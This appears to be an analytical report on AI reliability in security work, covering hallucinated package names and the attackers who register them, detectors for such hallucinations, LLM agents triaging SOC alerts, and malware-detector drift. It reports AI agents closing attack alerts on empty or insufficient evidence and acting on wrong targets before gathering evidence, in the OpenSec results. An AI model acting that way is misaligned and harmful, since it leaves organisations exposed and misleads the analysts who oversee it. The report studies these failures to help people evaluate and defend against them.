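Another approach is to give a checking model the answer and documents that should support it, such as a package's manual or the logs of an incident. The model checks each claim against the documents. It doesn't compare answers with one another, so repeating a false claim across answers doesn't make it more likely to pass.

*HalluGuard* (2025) reports results on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported. MiniCheck-7B, a small model built to check such claims, scored 77.4 per cent, and Qwen3-32B, a larger general-purpose model, scored 77.6 per cent. Each score is a balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims the model passes and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Averaged the same way, each model's error rate was about 23 per cent.

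The earlier arithmetic on base rates also applies here. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and the checker is right 77.4 per cent of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. It catches about 39 of the 50 unsupported claims but also flags about 215 of the 950 supported ones, so only 15 per cent of its flags are correct. An analyst who has to review all 254 flagged claims might prefer to read the original logs.

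The average also hides large differences. MiniCheck-7B scored 88 per cent on one of the collection's 11 test sets and 59 per cent on another, which is not much better than guessing. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers test such detectors, argues that a score depends on both the detector and the test. A vendor's score on news summaries is weak evidence of how well its detector will work on incident reports.

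*Mycelium* also separates support from truth, since a document can support a false claim and a true claim can lack support in the documents supplied. A checker given Alibaba's instructions would have passed the install command for huggingface-cli because the instructions contained it. A checker given the 237 repositories that mentioned react-codeshift would have passed that package too. This method works only if someone chooses documents that no language model has contaminated.

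### Reading the model's internal state

As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers, layer by layer, before it produces the next word. Researchers call such a list a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and estimates whether the answer is false. In its simplest form, which *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) sets out as a baseline, the estimate is

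probability of hallucination = σ(w · u)

where u is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. Developers find the weights by training on answers that they already know to be true or false. A probe needs only one answer, so it costs much less to run than ten repeats. It might also catch an invention that repeats, provided the hidden state differs in some way from that of a true answer.

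In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 on one set of questions and 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, the hardest of the four sets tested. They did better than methods that sample several answers. Farquhar and colleagues found the opposite. A similar probe averaged 0.687 in their tests, while semantic entropy, which samples several answers, averaged 0.790 and did better even on the kind of questions the probe had trained on. Part of the difference may be that their probe read the model's final hidden state, whereas the 2026 study reported results from whichever layer scored best.

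*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both simple probes and more elaborate detectors performed almost at random on data unlike their training data. A probe that a vendor trained on trivia may therefore be useless for package names or firewall logs. To find out, the customer would have to label examples from its own work and test the probe on them.

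Customers of a hosted model usually cannot see its hidden states. *Grounding Probes* (2026) instead has a second, openly available model read the finished answer and applies the probe to that model's hidden states. The probe scored 0.763 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, while the detector it was compared with scored 0.792. The probe's score fell to about 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in only about 10 per cent of their answers.

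Rarer hallucinations could cause much of that fall even if the probe worked as well as before. A detector that catches 80 per cent of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20 per cent of good answers has an F1 of 0.80 when half of all answers are hallucinated. When one in ten is hallucinated, its F1 drops to 0.44 because most of its flags are false alarms. The best coding assistants invent fewer than one package in 20, so the same detector would have an even lower F1 on their output.

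### Looking the name up

A simpler test for package names is to look them up in the registry. If PyPI or npm has no package of that name, the recommendation is wrong, however often the model repeats it. Checking with a language model instead is less reliable. Spracklen and colleagues tested whether four models could judge if package names were valid. Three identified names they had invented themselves with more than 75 per cent accuracy, but the fourth, CodeLlama, classified most names as valid. Using a related model may not help much either. In *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), a larger Llama model failed on about 84 per cent of the tasks that a smaller one had failed.

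A registry lookup produces some false alarms, mostly because a package can have two names. Programs refer to OpenCV, a popular image-processing package, as cv2, but developers install it as opencv-python. The first versions of Churilov's study compared names with a 2025 list and reported 1,394 invented mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5. After Churilov rechecked every name against the live registries, 1,098 remained, so about 79 per cent of the original flags were right. Of the rest, 189 were second names like cv2, and 51 referred to packages that already existed when the model named them.

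The more serious error is a false negative. Once an attacker has registered a package under an invented name, the lookup finds it in the registry and passes it, so the check stops working when the name becomes dangerous.

The same problem affects the research. Spracklen and colleagues counted a name as invented only if it was missing from their lists, and they point out that attackers may already have registered some of the names on those lists. Churilov counted a name only if no package by that name existed when the model produced it. Both definitions exclude invented names that an attacker had registered before the test. Both rates are therefore lower bounds, and the excluded names may be the most dangerous.

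Raj and Sahu tried to close this gap with a second check. If a name exists on PyPI, a classifier examines the name and the registry's information about the package, such as how many people maintain it and whether it links to the code-sharing site GitHub. On 300 tasks, many of them worded to provoke made-up package names, the two checks raised 179 flags. Half were for names that existed on PyPI, which a lookup alone would have passed.

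Of the 90 flags for existing names, 36 were for a single name, pil, which programs use to refer to a real package called Pillow. Raj and Sahu do not show that any of the flagged packages was malicious. The classifier had F1 scores between 0.83 and 1.00, but each test contained only two to 12 invented packages. The classifier also relies almost entirely on the number of maintainers and the GitHub link, and an attacker could probably fake both.

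### What an approved-package list adds

An approved-package list contains the packages that someone in the organisation has examined and decided to trust. A lookup shows only that somebody, possibly an attacker, has published a package under that name. With a list, an attacker who registers react-codeshift gains nothing, because nobody at the company has approved the package.

With the list in place, the assistant invents as many packages as before, but they do much less damage. The list does not detect hallucinations, so the organisation no longer has to choose a threshold or depend on a detector trained on somebody else's data.

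Spracklen and colleagues think a list of known good packages would be more effective than a plain lookup, but call it "blunt and reactive" because someone has to keep verifying and updating it. If approval takes three weeks, developers will look for ways around it. The researchers suggest popularity as one possible basis for the list. That would save effort, but it might have let in huggingface-cli, a package with a hallucinated name that was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.

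Companies can enforce a list by keeping an internal copy of the approved packages and setting every computer to install only from that copy. This must include the servers that build the company's software and any coding agents. A rule telling developers to check package names before installing would not have stopped the agents that tried to install react-codeshift every day. The list should also record the approved version of each package, because an attacker who takes over a trusted package can publish a harmful update under its real name.

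The other methods are still useful for text that can't be checked against a registry or list, such as an incident summary. Repeating a question ten times requires no special access, and a team can reserve it for the few statements that would change a decision. Someone should check the logs if the answers disagree, and should also check them for important statements when the answers agree, because consistent answers can still be false.

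### What a leader could have asked

A security leader whose developers use coding assistants could ask what happens when a person or an agent tries to install a package the company has not approved.

A good answer is that installing an unapproved package fails on every laptop, build server and agent. A good answer also includes who approves new packages, how long approval usually takes, how many installations were blocked last month, and how many of those were for package names that did not exist. The last figure gives the company its own measure of how often its assistants invent packages. "The assistant checks that the package exists" is a bad answer because an attacker's package would pass that check. "Our developers review the code" is a partial answer because harmful code may run during installation, before anyone reviews it.

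The leader can also ask for a demonstration in which someone tries to install a real, harmless package that is not on the list. The package should be real because an invented name would fail to install even if the company had no list.

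## AI agents that close security alerts without enough evidence

Closing a security alert implies that nothing harmful happened. A reviewer can catch an invented package name by looking it up in a registry, but there is no similar list of harmless alerts to check an agent's decision against. Wrong closures also tend to stay hidden, because nobody may look at the alert again.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make this mistake. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that handles alerts.) Its test, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded logs, including a multi-stage attack, through a security monitoring system. The test used a sample of 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. An agent received one alert at a time, searched the surrounding logs, and either closed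 the alert or escalated it to an analyst.

### Five agents built on one model

All five agents used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and the same search tools. The single-pass agent made up to three searches and then decided. ReAct, a common design, made up to five searches, using each result to choose the next. The majority-vote agent ran ReAct three times and took the most common decision. Self-Refine criticised its own decision and could change it. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) could also change its decision, after writing and answering questions to check it. The counts below are calculated from the published rates and scores.

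| Agent | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | 116 | 15 |
| Majority vote | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | 115 | 65 |
| CoVe | 158 | 69 |

The simplest agent missed the fewest attack alerts, but it still missed 40.4 per cent of them. CoVe processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed 70.2 per cent.

These rates are per alert, though, and all 225 alerts came from one attack campaign. An analyst who received the 134 that the single-pass agent escalated would very probably have noticed the attack. An intruder who sets off only one or two alerts would have a much better chance of going unnoticed.

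### What the agents did before closing an alert

Tsegai and colleagues analysed the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations. The clearest pattern was that ReAct closed attack alerts more often when its searches found nothing. It closed 69 of 70 attack alerts (98.6 per cent) when none of its searches returned a record, and 47 of 155 (30.3 per cent) when at least one did.

A search can come back empty because nothing happened, or because the agent searched the wrong computer or the wrong hour. None of the five designs checked whether the agent had searched enough. Across all five, agents that found no records closed 937 alerts correctly and 211 attack alerts wrongly, so 81.6 per cent of those closures were right. But 82.0 per cent of all the alerts were benign, so closing every alert unread would have been right about as often.

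A redesigned agent, described below, used the same tools and found at least one record for every attack alert. This suggests that attacks leaving few traces, and so being harder to recognise, is not the only reason for the misses. Empty searches also account for only some of the 602 misses, since the other 391 came after a search had found something.

An agent should arguably search harder before closing an alert than before escalating it, because an analyst will look at an escalated alert anyway. These agents made roughly the same number of searches in both cases, differing by at most 25 per cent. Four of the five made fewer successful searches before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 before closing and 1.24 before escalating.

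Two self-review methods, Self-Refine and CoVe, made the decisions worse. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. CoVe changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. Self-Refine raised the number of false alarms from 8 to 65, whereas CoVe reduced the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67. Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes after only rereading evidence it already had. A vendor's promise that an agent double-checks its own work is therefore not reassuring unless the vendor also shows how many decisions the checking corrected and how many it made wrong.

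### Right in 89 per cent of closures

The majority-vote agent shows how a vendor could make a poor result look good. It escalated 106 of the alerts (8.5 per cent), of which 103 were attack-related and three were false alarms. It closed the other 1,141, of which 1,019 were benign and 122 were attack-related.

share of closures that were right = 1,019 ÷ 1,141 = 89.3 per cent

share of attack alerts missed = 122 ÷ 225 = 54.2 per cent

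Both figures are true, but the first, like plain accuracy, looks better when attacks are rarer. If only 20 of 10,000 alerts were attacks, 99.9 per cent of the closures made by an agent with the same false-negative rate would be correct. A leader who hears a figure like that should ask for the false-negative rate.

### A redesigned agent

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA, which divides the work among several roles. An investigator searches the logs and proposes a decision, citing the records behind it. A challenger sees the proposal and the records but not the investigator's reasoning, and objects if the records contradict the proposal or something important is missing. A judge then decides or asks for another round of searching. To close an alert, the judge needs either evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation.

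In one case, the investigator was 95 per cent confident that seven logins to an email account within three minutes were an attack. The challenger pointed out that none of the logins had failed or come from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judge correctly closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven attack alerts (3.1 per cent) and raised 12 false alarms. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, and cost about 11 cents per alert.

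The results suggest that the credit does not belong to the challenger and the judge. The judge overturned 31 of the investigator's decisions, but all 31 were false alarms, and it recovered none of the missed attack alerts. Tsegai and colleagues also tested removing roles one at a time on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them attack-related.

| Roles kept | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens of text per alert |
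|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The investigator alone missed as many attack alerts as the full design did. The other two roles removed four false alarms and used more than five times as much text. Independent review did better than self-review here, but its measured benefit was fewer false alarms. Differences of one or two alerts could easily be due to chance.

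Most of the reduction in missed attacks therefore seems to come from the investigator. It is told that a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, that it should try other searches when one returns nothing, and that for scanning activity the alert itself may be the only sign of an attack. Tsegai and colleagues report no run in which any of the original five agents received these instructions, so adding a few sentences to an original agent's instructions might have achieved much of the same reduction.

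The 3.1 per cent figure also comes from favourable conditions. The researchers designed AIDA in response to errors that the first five agents made on these same alerts. They tuned the instructions on 170 separate alerts, but those came from the same scenario. The advice about scanning also suits this test unusually well, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from someone scanning a website for hidden pages or weaknesses. AIDA missed four of the other five, including one of the two alerts about an intruder gaining higher privileges.

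In a second scenario from the same dataset family, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts with two false alarms. That is encouraging, but 20 alerts are too few to tell a 1 per cent miss rate from a 20 per cent one. AIDA's performance also depends on the model it uses. On the 300 alerts, it did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, as with GPT-4.1, but with Llama 3.1 8B it caught only five of the 54 attack alerts.

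### Two rules that would have done better

Each alert in ALERT-BENCH comes from a detection rule, and Tsegai and colleagues list how many attack-related and benign alerts each rule produced.

| Detection rule | Attack-related | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Web server 400 error | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated 400 errors from the same source | 33 | 0 |
| All other rules | 5 | 1,022 |

A 400 error is a web server's response to a request it cannot process. A filter that escalated every alert from the first two rules and closed the rest would have caught 220 of the 225 attack alerts with no false alarms. It would have caught more attack alerts than AIDA and raised fewer false alarms, without using a language model.

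This comparison is unfair to the agents because the filter's rules were chosen after the answers were known. At a company whose website produces 400 errors all day for innocent reasons, the same filter would flood the analysts with alerts. A fair comparison would use one set of alerts to choose the rules and another to test them. Tsegai and colleagues left out classifiers trained on labelled alerts because they wanted to compare agents that need no training, which is reasonable for research. But a security team with a year of investigated alerts already has labels, and should want to know whether an agent does better than a simple filter built from them.

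Few evaluations include such a baseline. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) does, and reports that an agent caught every attack while fixed rules caught 75 per cent. But the test had only six alerts, and the agent's advantage was one alert.

### Other agents and newer models

GPT-4.1 is an old model, so the exact miss rates may not apply to products on sale today. Other evaluations cover newer models but measure different things.

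*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) compared a group of specialised agents with a single agent on alerts from real companies. The group reduced the false-positive rate from 24.9 to 14.2 per cent, but took about two and a half minutes per alert instead of 45 seconds. Some of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a vendor. The main results give an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts that needed action, but omit recall, the share of those alerts that the system caught. A system with that F1 score could miss anywhere from none to 36 per cent of them, so a buyer cannot work out the most important figure from it.

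*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 analysed incidents significantly better than earlier ones, but still had much room for improvement. The researchers assumed that the necessary evidence was intact and accessible, and gave the agent the relevant files, so their test provides little evidence about whether an agent would have looked in the right place.

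An agent can also be allowed to answer that it does not know. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) allowed three verdicts, malicious, benign and uncertain, and ran each of four models 100 times on logs from an attack and 100 times on logs from a quiet period. GPT-5-mini called the attack malicious every time and the quiet period uncertain every time, so it never missed the attack but also never closed an alert. Without the log investigation it had answered "uncertain" in all 200 runs, so searching the logs clearly helped. However, the runs repeat just two half-hour windows, so the 100 per cent detection rate is based on a single attack.

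Some agents make the opposite mistake and act before they have enough evidence of a threat. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave four models 40 simulated incidents each and let them isolate computers, block web domains and reset accounts. The scoring did not penalise failing to act. GPT-5.2 took action in every incident, and in 82.5 per cent of them it acted on at least one wrong target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited longer and acted on a wrong target in 45 per cent. Neither model's behaviour would be acceptable on a company's live servers. Between 46 and 62 per cent of the models' actions came before they had fetched trustworthy evidence about the target.

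*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models as agents that reconstruct an intrusion from logs and cite the records that prove each step. With full logs, GPT-6 Astra found enough evidence for 80 per cent of the attacker's provable actions, against 61 per cent for GPT-5.5. But the records cited in Astra's reports were enough to prove only 51 per cent, so an analyst who relied on the report would have lacked proof for many steps that the agent had found evidence for.

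None of these studies reports a false-negative rate for the latest commercial models when they close alerts. Newer models probably search better, but a vendor that claims they have solved this problem should have to show its own false-negative counts.

### Removing the key evidence

A security team can test for unsupported closures with an old incident whose cause it knows. It first gives the agent the alert with the full logs, then repeats the test without the records that prove the attack. In the second test, the agent should escalate the alert or report that it cannot tell whether an attack happened. If it closes the alert as harmless, it is treating the missing records as evidence that there was no attack.

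A third run, with the same number of unrelated records removed, is needed to check whether the agent changes its answer simply because the logs are different. Wang and colleagues built both kinds of removal into their benchmark. They also had to remove every combination of records that could prove the chosen action, because 63 per cent of the actions provable from full logs could be proved by more than one combination. Deleting a single login record may therefore reveal nothing about the agent, which might correctly infer the login from another source.

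*SoK* (2026), a review of intrusion detection research, likewise argues that a system should report a result as undetermined rather than negative when the evidence does not settle the question. It finds that no detection system yet reasons formally about whether its evidence is complete.

Results from other fields suggest that many models would fail the test. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which large models answered instead of abstaining when the supplied documents didn't contain enough evidence. In *Identity or Evidence?* (2026), an agent doing life-science tasks was overconfident when researchers hid key identifying information, and underconfident when it did well. Fact-checking and biology are quite different from log analysis, so these results are a reason to run the test but don't predict its outcome.

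The team should judge the agent by what it does with the alert. A model's stated confidence is not a reliable signal, according to research cited in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests agents on pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, does not count an agent as abstaining if it expresses doubt but carries out the critical action anyway. This strict rule would suit alerts too, so an agent that closes an alert with a note about "limited visibility" would not count as having abstained.

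### When to escalate

How much doubt should be enough to escalate an alert depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. If p is the chance that the alert is a real attack, closing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm. Escalating is cheaper when

p > C_false alarm ÷ (C_false alarm + C_miss)

Suppose a false alarm costs $25 in analyst time and a missed attack costs $10,000 on average. The agent should then escalate any alert whose chance of being an attack is above 25 ÷ 10,025, which is about 0.25 per cent, or one in 400. An agent that is 95 per cent sure an alert is harmless should still escalate it, because closing it has an expected cost of $500, while escalating it has an expected cost of about $24.

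It is hard to estimate p because the agent's own confidence is a poor guide. A team can instead have people investigate a random sample of closed alerts and count the attacks. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one closure in 400 is an attack, the team would need to check about 1,200 closures and find no attacks. It can spread this work over several months, as long as the agent and the mix of alerts stay much the same.

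In ALERT-BENCH, seven of the 1,017 alerts that AIDA closed (0.7 per cent) were attack-related. If each of those seven had cost $10,000, it would have been cheaper to have analysts read every alert. Attacks are much rarer in most real alert queues, which makes closing alerts safer. With 20 attacks among 10,000 alerts and the same error rates, about one in 16,000 closed alerts would be an attack. Whether the agent's savings justify the risk therefore depends on the queue, and a company might let it close login alerts from office laptops but not alerts from the payroll server.

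### What a leader could have asked

A security leader who is considering such an agent could ask what it must find before it may close an alert.

An agent should close an alert only after it finds a specific harmless explanation, such as a scheduled backup or an approved change, and records where it found it. If its searches find nothing or a log source is unavailable, it should escalate the alert. As evidence that the agent works this way, the vendor or team should report how many real attacks were in its test and how many of them the agent closed, along with the result of a simple filter on the same alerts. The test should preferably use the company's own past alerts. The vendor or team should also be able to show a run in which someone removed the key records and the agent escalated the alert.

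"It is right in 99 per cent of closures" is a bad answer because an agent that closes every alert could achieve the same figure. "A second agent reviews each decision" is a partial answer because the reviewer in AIDA removed false alarms but did not recover a missed attack alert. "An analyst can review the closures" is also a partial answer unless somebody has measured how many wrong closures the analysts catch.

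## Malware detectors that lose accuracy as malware changes

Unlike the agents that closed alerts on thin evidence, which were already missing attacks when researchers first tested them, a malware detector can pass a fair test and start failing later, because criminals keep rewriting their programs to evade it. *Trident* (2026) cites research that found malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services, read the results and change the code until nothing detects it.

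These detectors stay as the organisation or its vendor trained them while the kinds of files they inspect change. A hosted model, by contrast, may be replaced by its provider. Most of the detectors are classifiers that inspect a file without running it, using features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls.

### Three kinds of drift

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, distinguish three changes that can make a trained detector less reliable.

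A detector's inputs can change, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, when a new version of Android comes out, both harmless and malicious apps may start to use its new functions. The detector may still work well enough if the features that used to distinguish malware from harmless apps still do.

Attacks can also become more or less common (prior probability shift). Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of malware and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless files. If malware rises from 1 to 5 per cent of files during a campaign, precision rises from about 31 to 70 per cent. When the campaign ends, precision falls back to 31 per cent, although the detector still catches the same share of malware and wrongly flags the same share of harmless files.

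Concept drift, in the strict sense, is a change in what a given set of features indicates. Barbero and colleagues point out that a request for the phone's contacts is suspicious in a torch app but not in a messaging app. If criminals start disguising spyware as messaging apps, a set of features that used to indicate a harmless app may then indicate spyware.

Security researchers usually call all three changes concept drift, and it is often hard to tell how much each has contributed to a detector's errors. The remedies differ, though. A change in how common attacks are may need only a new threshold. But if spyware looks exactly like a messaging app to the detector, the detector needs new features, because retraining on the old ones can't separate the two.

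### Detectors that trained on the future

For years, the usual way of testing malware detectors hid this problem. Researchers shuffled several years of files and divided them into ten parts. They trained the detector on nine parts, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. Shuffling mixes the years, so a detector might be trained on malware from 2016 and tested on malware from 2014. Malware also comes in families of similar programs. After shuffling, the training files probably include a member of almost every family in the test set, whereas a detector in real use has no examples of the families that will appear next year.

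Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues measured how much difference this makes in *TESSERACT* (2018). They retested two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of them malware. They first used the shuffled test, then trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores.

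| Detector | Shuffled test | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

MaMaDroid's developers had reported an F1 of up to 0.99 in a test where 86 per cent of the apps were malware. Using a realistic proportion of malware caused most of the drop from 0.99 to 0.83, and putting the apps in date order caused the further drop to 0.32.

In the dated test, MaMaDroid missed 5,689 malicious apps and raised only 274 false alarms. Nobody reviewing its alerts would have seen the missed apps.

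Pendlebury and colleagues summarise accuracy over time in one number, the area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the detector's score in month k and the test lasts N months, then

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] ÷ 2

where the sum runs over each pair of neighbouring months. For a detector with F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four successive months, the pairs average 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, so its AUT is 0.70. The 0.58 and 0.32 in the table are AUT values over 24 months.

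*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition that still ranks Android detectors by AUT. But a detector that scores 0.7 every month has the same AUT as the one that fell from 0.9 to 0.5, and a buyer would want to know which one they are getting. In the TESSERACT tests, a deep-learning detector had the best AUT over two years (0.64), but Drebin did better in the first few months. A company that retrains every quarter might therefore be better off with Drebin.

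If the harmless apps in a collection are newer than the malicious ones, a detector may also learn to tell them apart by year, an accidental clue that is useless in practice.

### How fast newer detectors decay

The longest record is LAMDA, which covers about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained four common types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later years without retraining. These are the results for LightGBM, the type that did best on the training years.

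| Test apps from | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 0.97 | under 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The share of malware missed (the miss rate) is the most useful of these figures because it does not depend on how common malware is in the test, whereas F1 partly does. Haque and colleagues could not find enough malware for 2017 or for 2023 to 2025, and F1 fell most sharply in 2017 and 2024. Scarcity may therefore explain some of the decline in F1, but not the rise in the miss rate. The averages also hide large differences between years, with a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points for the miss rate in 2016–17.

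A sensible vendor would not go 11 years without updating a detector, so LAMDA is better evidence of what happens without maintenance than of how products perform. Studies over shorter periods found much less decay. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on a year of files, mostly for Windows, and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of harmless files, it caught 94.5 per cent of the malware. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports that the F1 of a detector based on the original EMBER work fell from 0.948 on files from mid-2023 to 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024.

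A detector can do well on average over all malware and still do badly on the files that matter most. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. In the ordinary test, a random harmless file was rated as more suspicious than a random malicious one about 0.3 per cent of the time. With the initially undetected malware, this happened 4.6 per cent of the time, about 15 times as often.

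They also tested the detector on 75 malware families that were absent from its training files. A summary score based on precision and recall fell from about 0.997 to 0.899, and they concluded that the detector does worse on new families. Their conclusion is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. About half the files in the ordinary test were malicious, compared with one in 113 in the test of new families, and part of the fall comes from this smaller share of malicious files.

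Other kinds of detector also lose accuracy over time. *DRIFT* (2026) examined classifiers that recognise the web addresses malware generates to contact its operators. On test data running up to 2025, their miss rates rose sharply as the gap between training and testing grew.

Some newer systems seem to resist drift. In *Moirae* (2026), a system of AI agents that observes apps as they run stayed about 87 to 92 per cent accurate on apps from 2017 to 2021, while the accuracy of a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92 to 62 per cent. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) found no significant decline in performance over nine months without retraining.

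These results may reflect a new form of the earlier mistake. The nine months in the System One study fell within what the paper calls the models' "knowledge horizon", so the underlying models may have trained on text about that malware or its techniques. Moirae's agents may have had the same advantage. A buyer should therefore ask when training ended for both the underlying model and the vendor's detector built on it.

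The System One study set a detection threshold using malware from one collection, then applied it to a collection from a different source and period. The detector missed about half the malware in the second collection. It still ranked the files usefully, but the threshold was wrong for them, and choosing a new one required files from the new source that were already known to be malicious or harmless.

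### What monitoring can show, and when

A team can look for drift in the incoming files, the detector's scores, or its accuracy. It can check the files and scores almost immediately, but it may have to wait months to measure accuracy because it must first learn which verdicts were correct.

To monitor inputs, the team compares recent files with the training files. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of doing this without knowing which verdicts were correct. The first draws a boundary around most of the older files and counts how many new files fall outside it. If the count rises from 50 in 1,000 files last month to 150 in 1,000 this month, the mix of files has probably changed. The second sorts files into clusters and checks whether the clusters have become more or less distinct.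 The third, maximum mean discrepancy, mathematically transforms two batches of files so that many kinds of difference show up in their averages, then compares those averages.

Score monitoring needs only the detector's output. A common measure, borrowed from credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). The team divides scores into bands and records the share of files in each band when it approves the detector. Later, it compares those expected shares, e, with the actual shares, a:

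PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum covers all bands.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | (a − e) × ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 55% | 0.036 |
| Middle | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| High | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
| PSI | | | about 0.12 |

If the shares had stayed the same, PSI would be 0. Under the customary rule, given in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, sets the upper limit for a small change at 0.2. A PSI of 0.12 is a small change under either rule.

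The 2023 review also reports criticism that these limits are the same regardless of the number of files or bands. With three bands and only 50 files, chance alone will push PSI above 0.12 about one time in 20. With 10,000 files, a value above 0.0006 would be equally unusual. A dashboard that turns amber at 0.1 whatever the sample size will give false alarms on small samples and miss real changes in large ones.

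Even a real change in PSI does not necessarily mean that accuracy has fallen. The high band might have doubled because of an attack campaign that the detector is recognising correctly. Or the company may have installed new accounting software on every laptop, adding thousands of harmless files that score in the middle band but stay below the threshold. In LAMDA, Haque and colleagues applied the same formula as PSI to inputs rather than scores, measuring how much the apps' features differed between years. The differences generally grew as the years got further apart, yet detection improved after 2018 and stayed better until 2022.

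A detector's accuracy can also collapse without setting off an alarm. Suppose 20 of 10,000 files are malicious and all 20 score in the high band. Attackers then change their malware so that all 20 score in the low band, and the detector goes from catching all of it to catching none. The shares of files in the low, middle and high bands move only from 70, 20 and 10 per cent to 70.2, 20 and 9.8 per cent. PSI is about 0.00005, less than chance alone would normally produce.

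Only ground truth would reveal that failure, and it arrives late. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file as harmless only if no antivirus product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. Pendlebury and colleagues cite research showing that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. An accuracy report based on settled verdicts may therefore reflect the detector's performance about a year earlier.

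Even these labels make detectors look somewhat better than they are. EMBER2024 labels a file malicious if at least five unrelated products detect it, and leaves out files for which the products' results are unclear. A customer's detector still has to classify those files. Malware that every product continues to miss is labeled harmless, so a detector that also misses it is scored as correct.

A company can get some correct labels sooner by having analysts examine a few files every week, including some that the detector passed. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 files a day.

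### Refusing to judge unfamiliar files

A detector can also withhold its verdict on files unlike those it was trained on. Barbero and colleagues built Transcendent, which adds this ability to an existing detector. Suppose the detector judges an app to be harmless. Transcendent calculates how unusual the app is for a harmless one, then does the same for, say, 1,000 known harmless apps. If only 12 of them are at least as unusual, the new app has a credibility of 12 ÷ 1,000, or 0.012. If the credibility is below a set limit, Transcendent rejects the verdict, and an analyst or another system examines the app.

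Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Without rejection, its AUT for F1 was 0.48. With one version of Transcendent, the AUT was 0.83 for the apps that Drebin still classified, and F1 stayed above 0.8 for two years. Rejecting apps based on the detector's own probabilities raised the AUT to only 0.53. A detector can assign a high probability to its verdict on a file unlike any in its training data, so a vendor's promise to send "low-confidence" files to an analyst may help less than a buyer would expect.

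The 0.83 excludes the hardest apps, which someone still has to examine. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day on average, well within the estimated capacity of 80. But the test contained fewer than 150 apps a day, so Transcendent rejected roughly one in five. At that rate, a company that scans 10,000 new files a day would have about 2,000 to examine. It could set a lower limit and reject fewer, but more of the detector's mistakes would get through.

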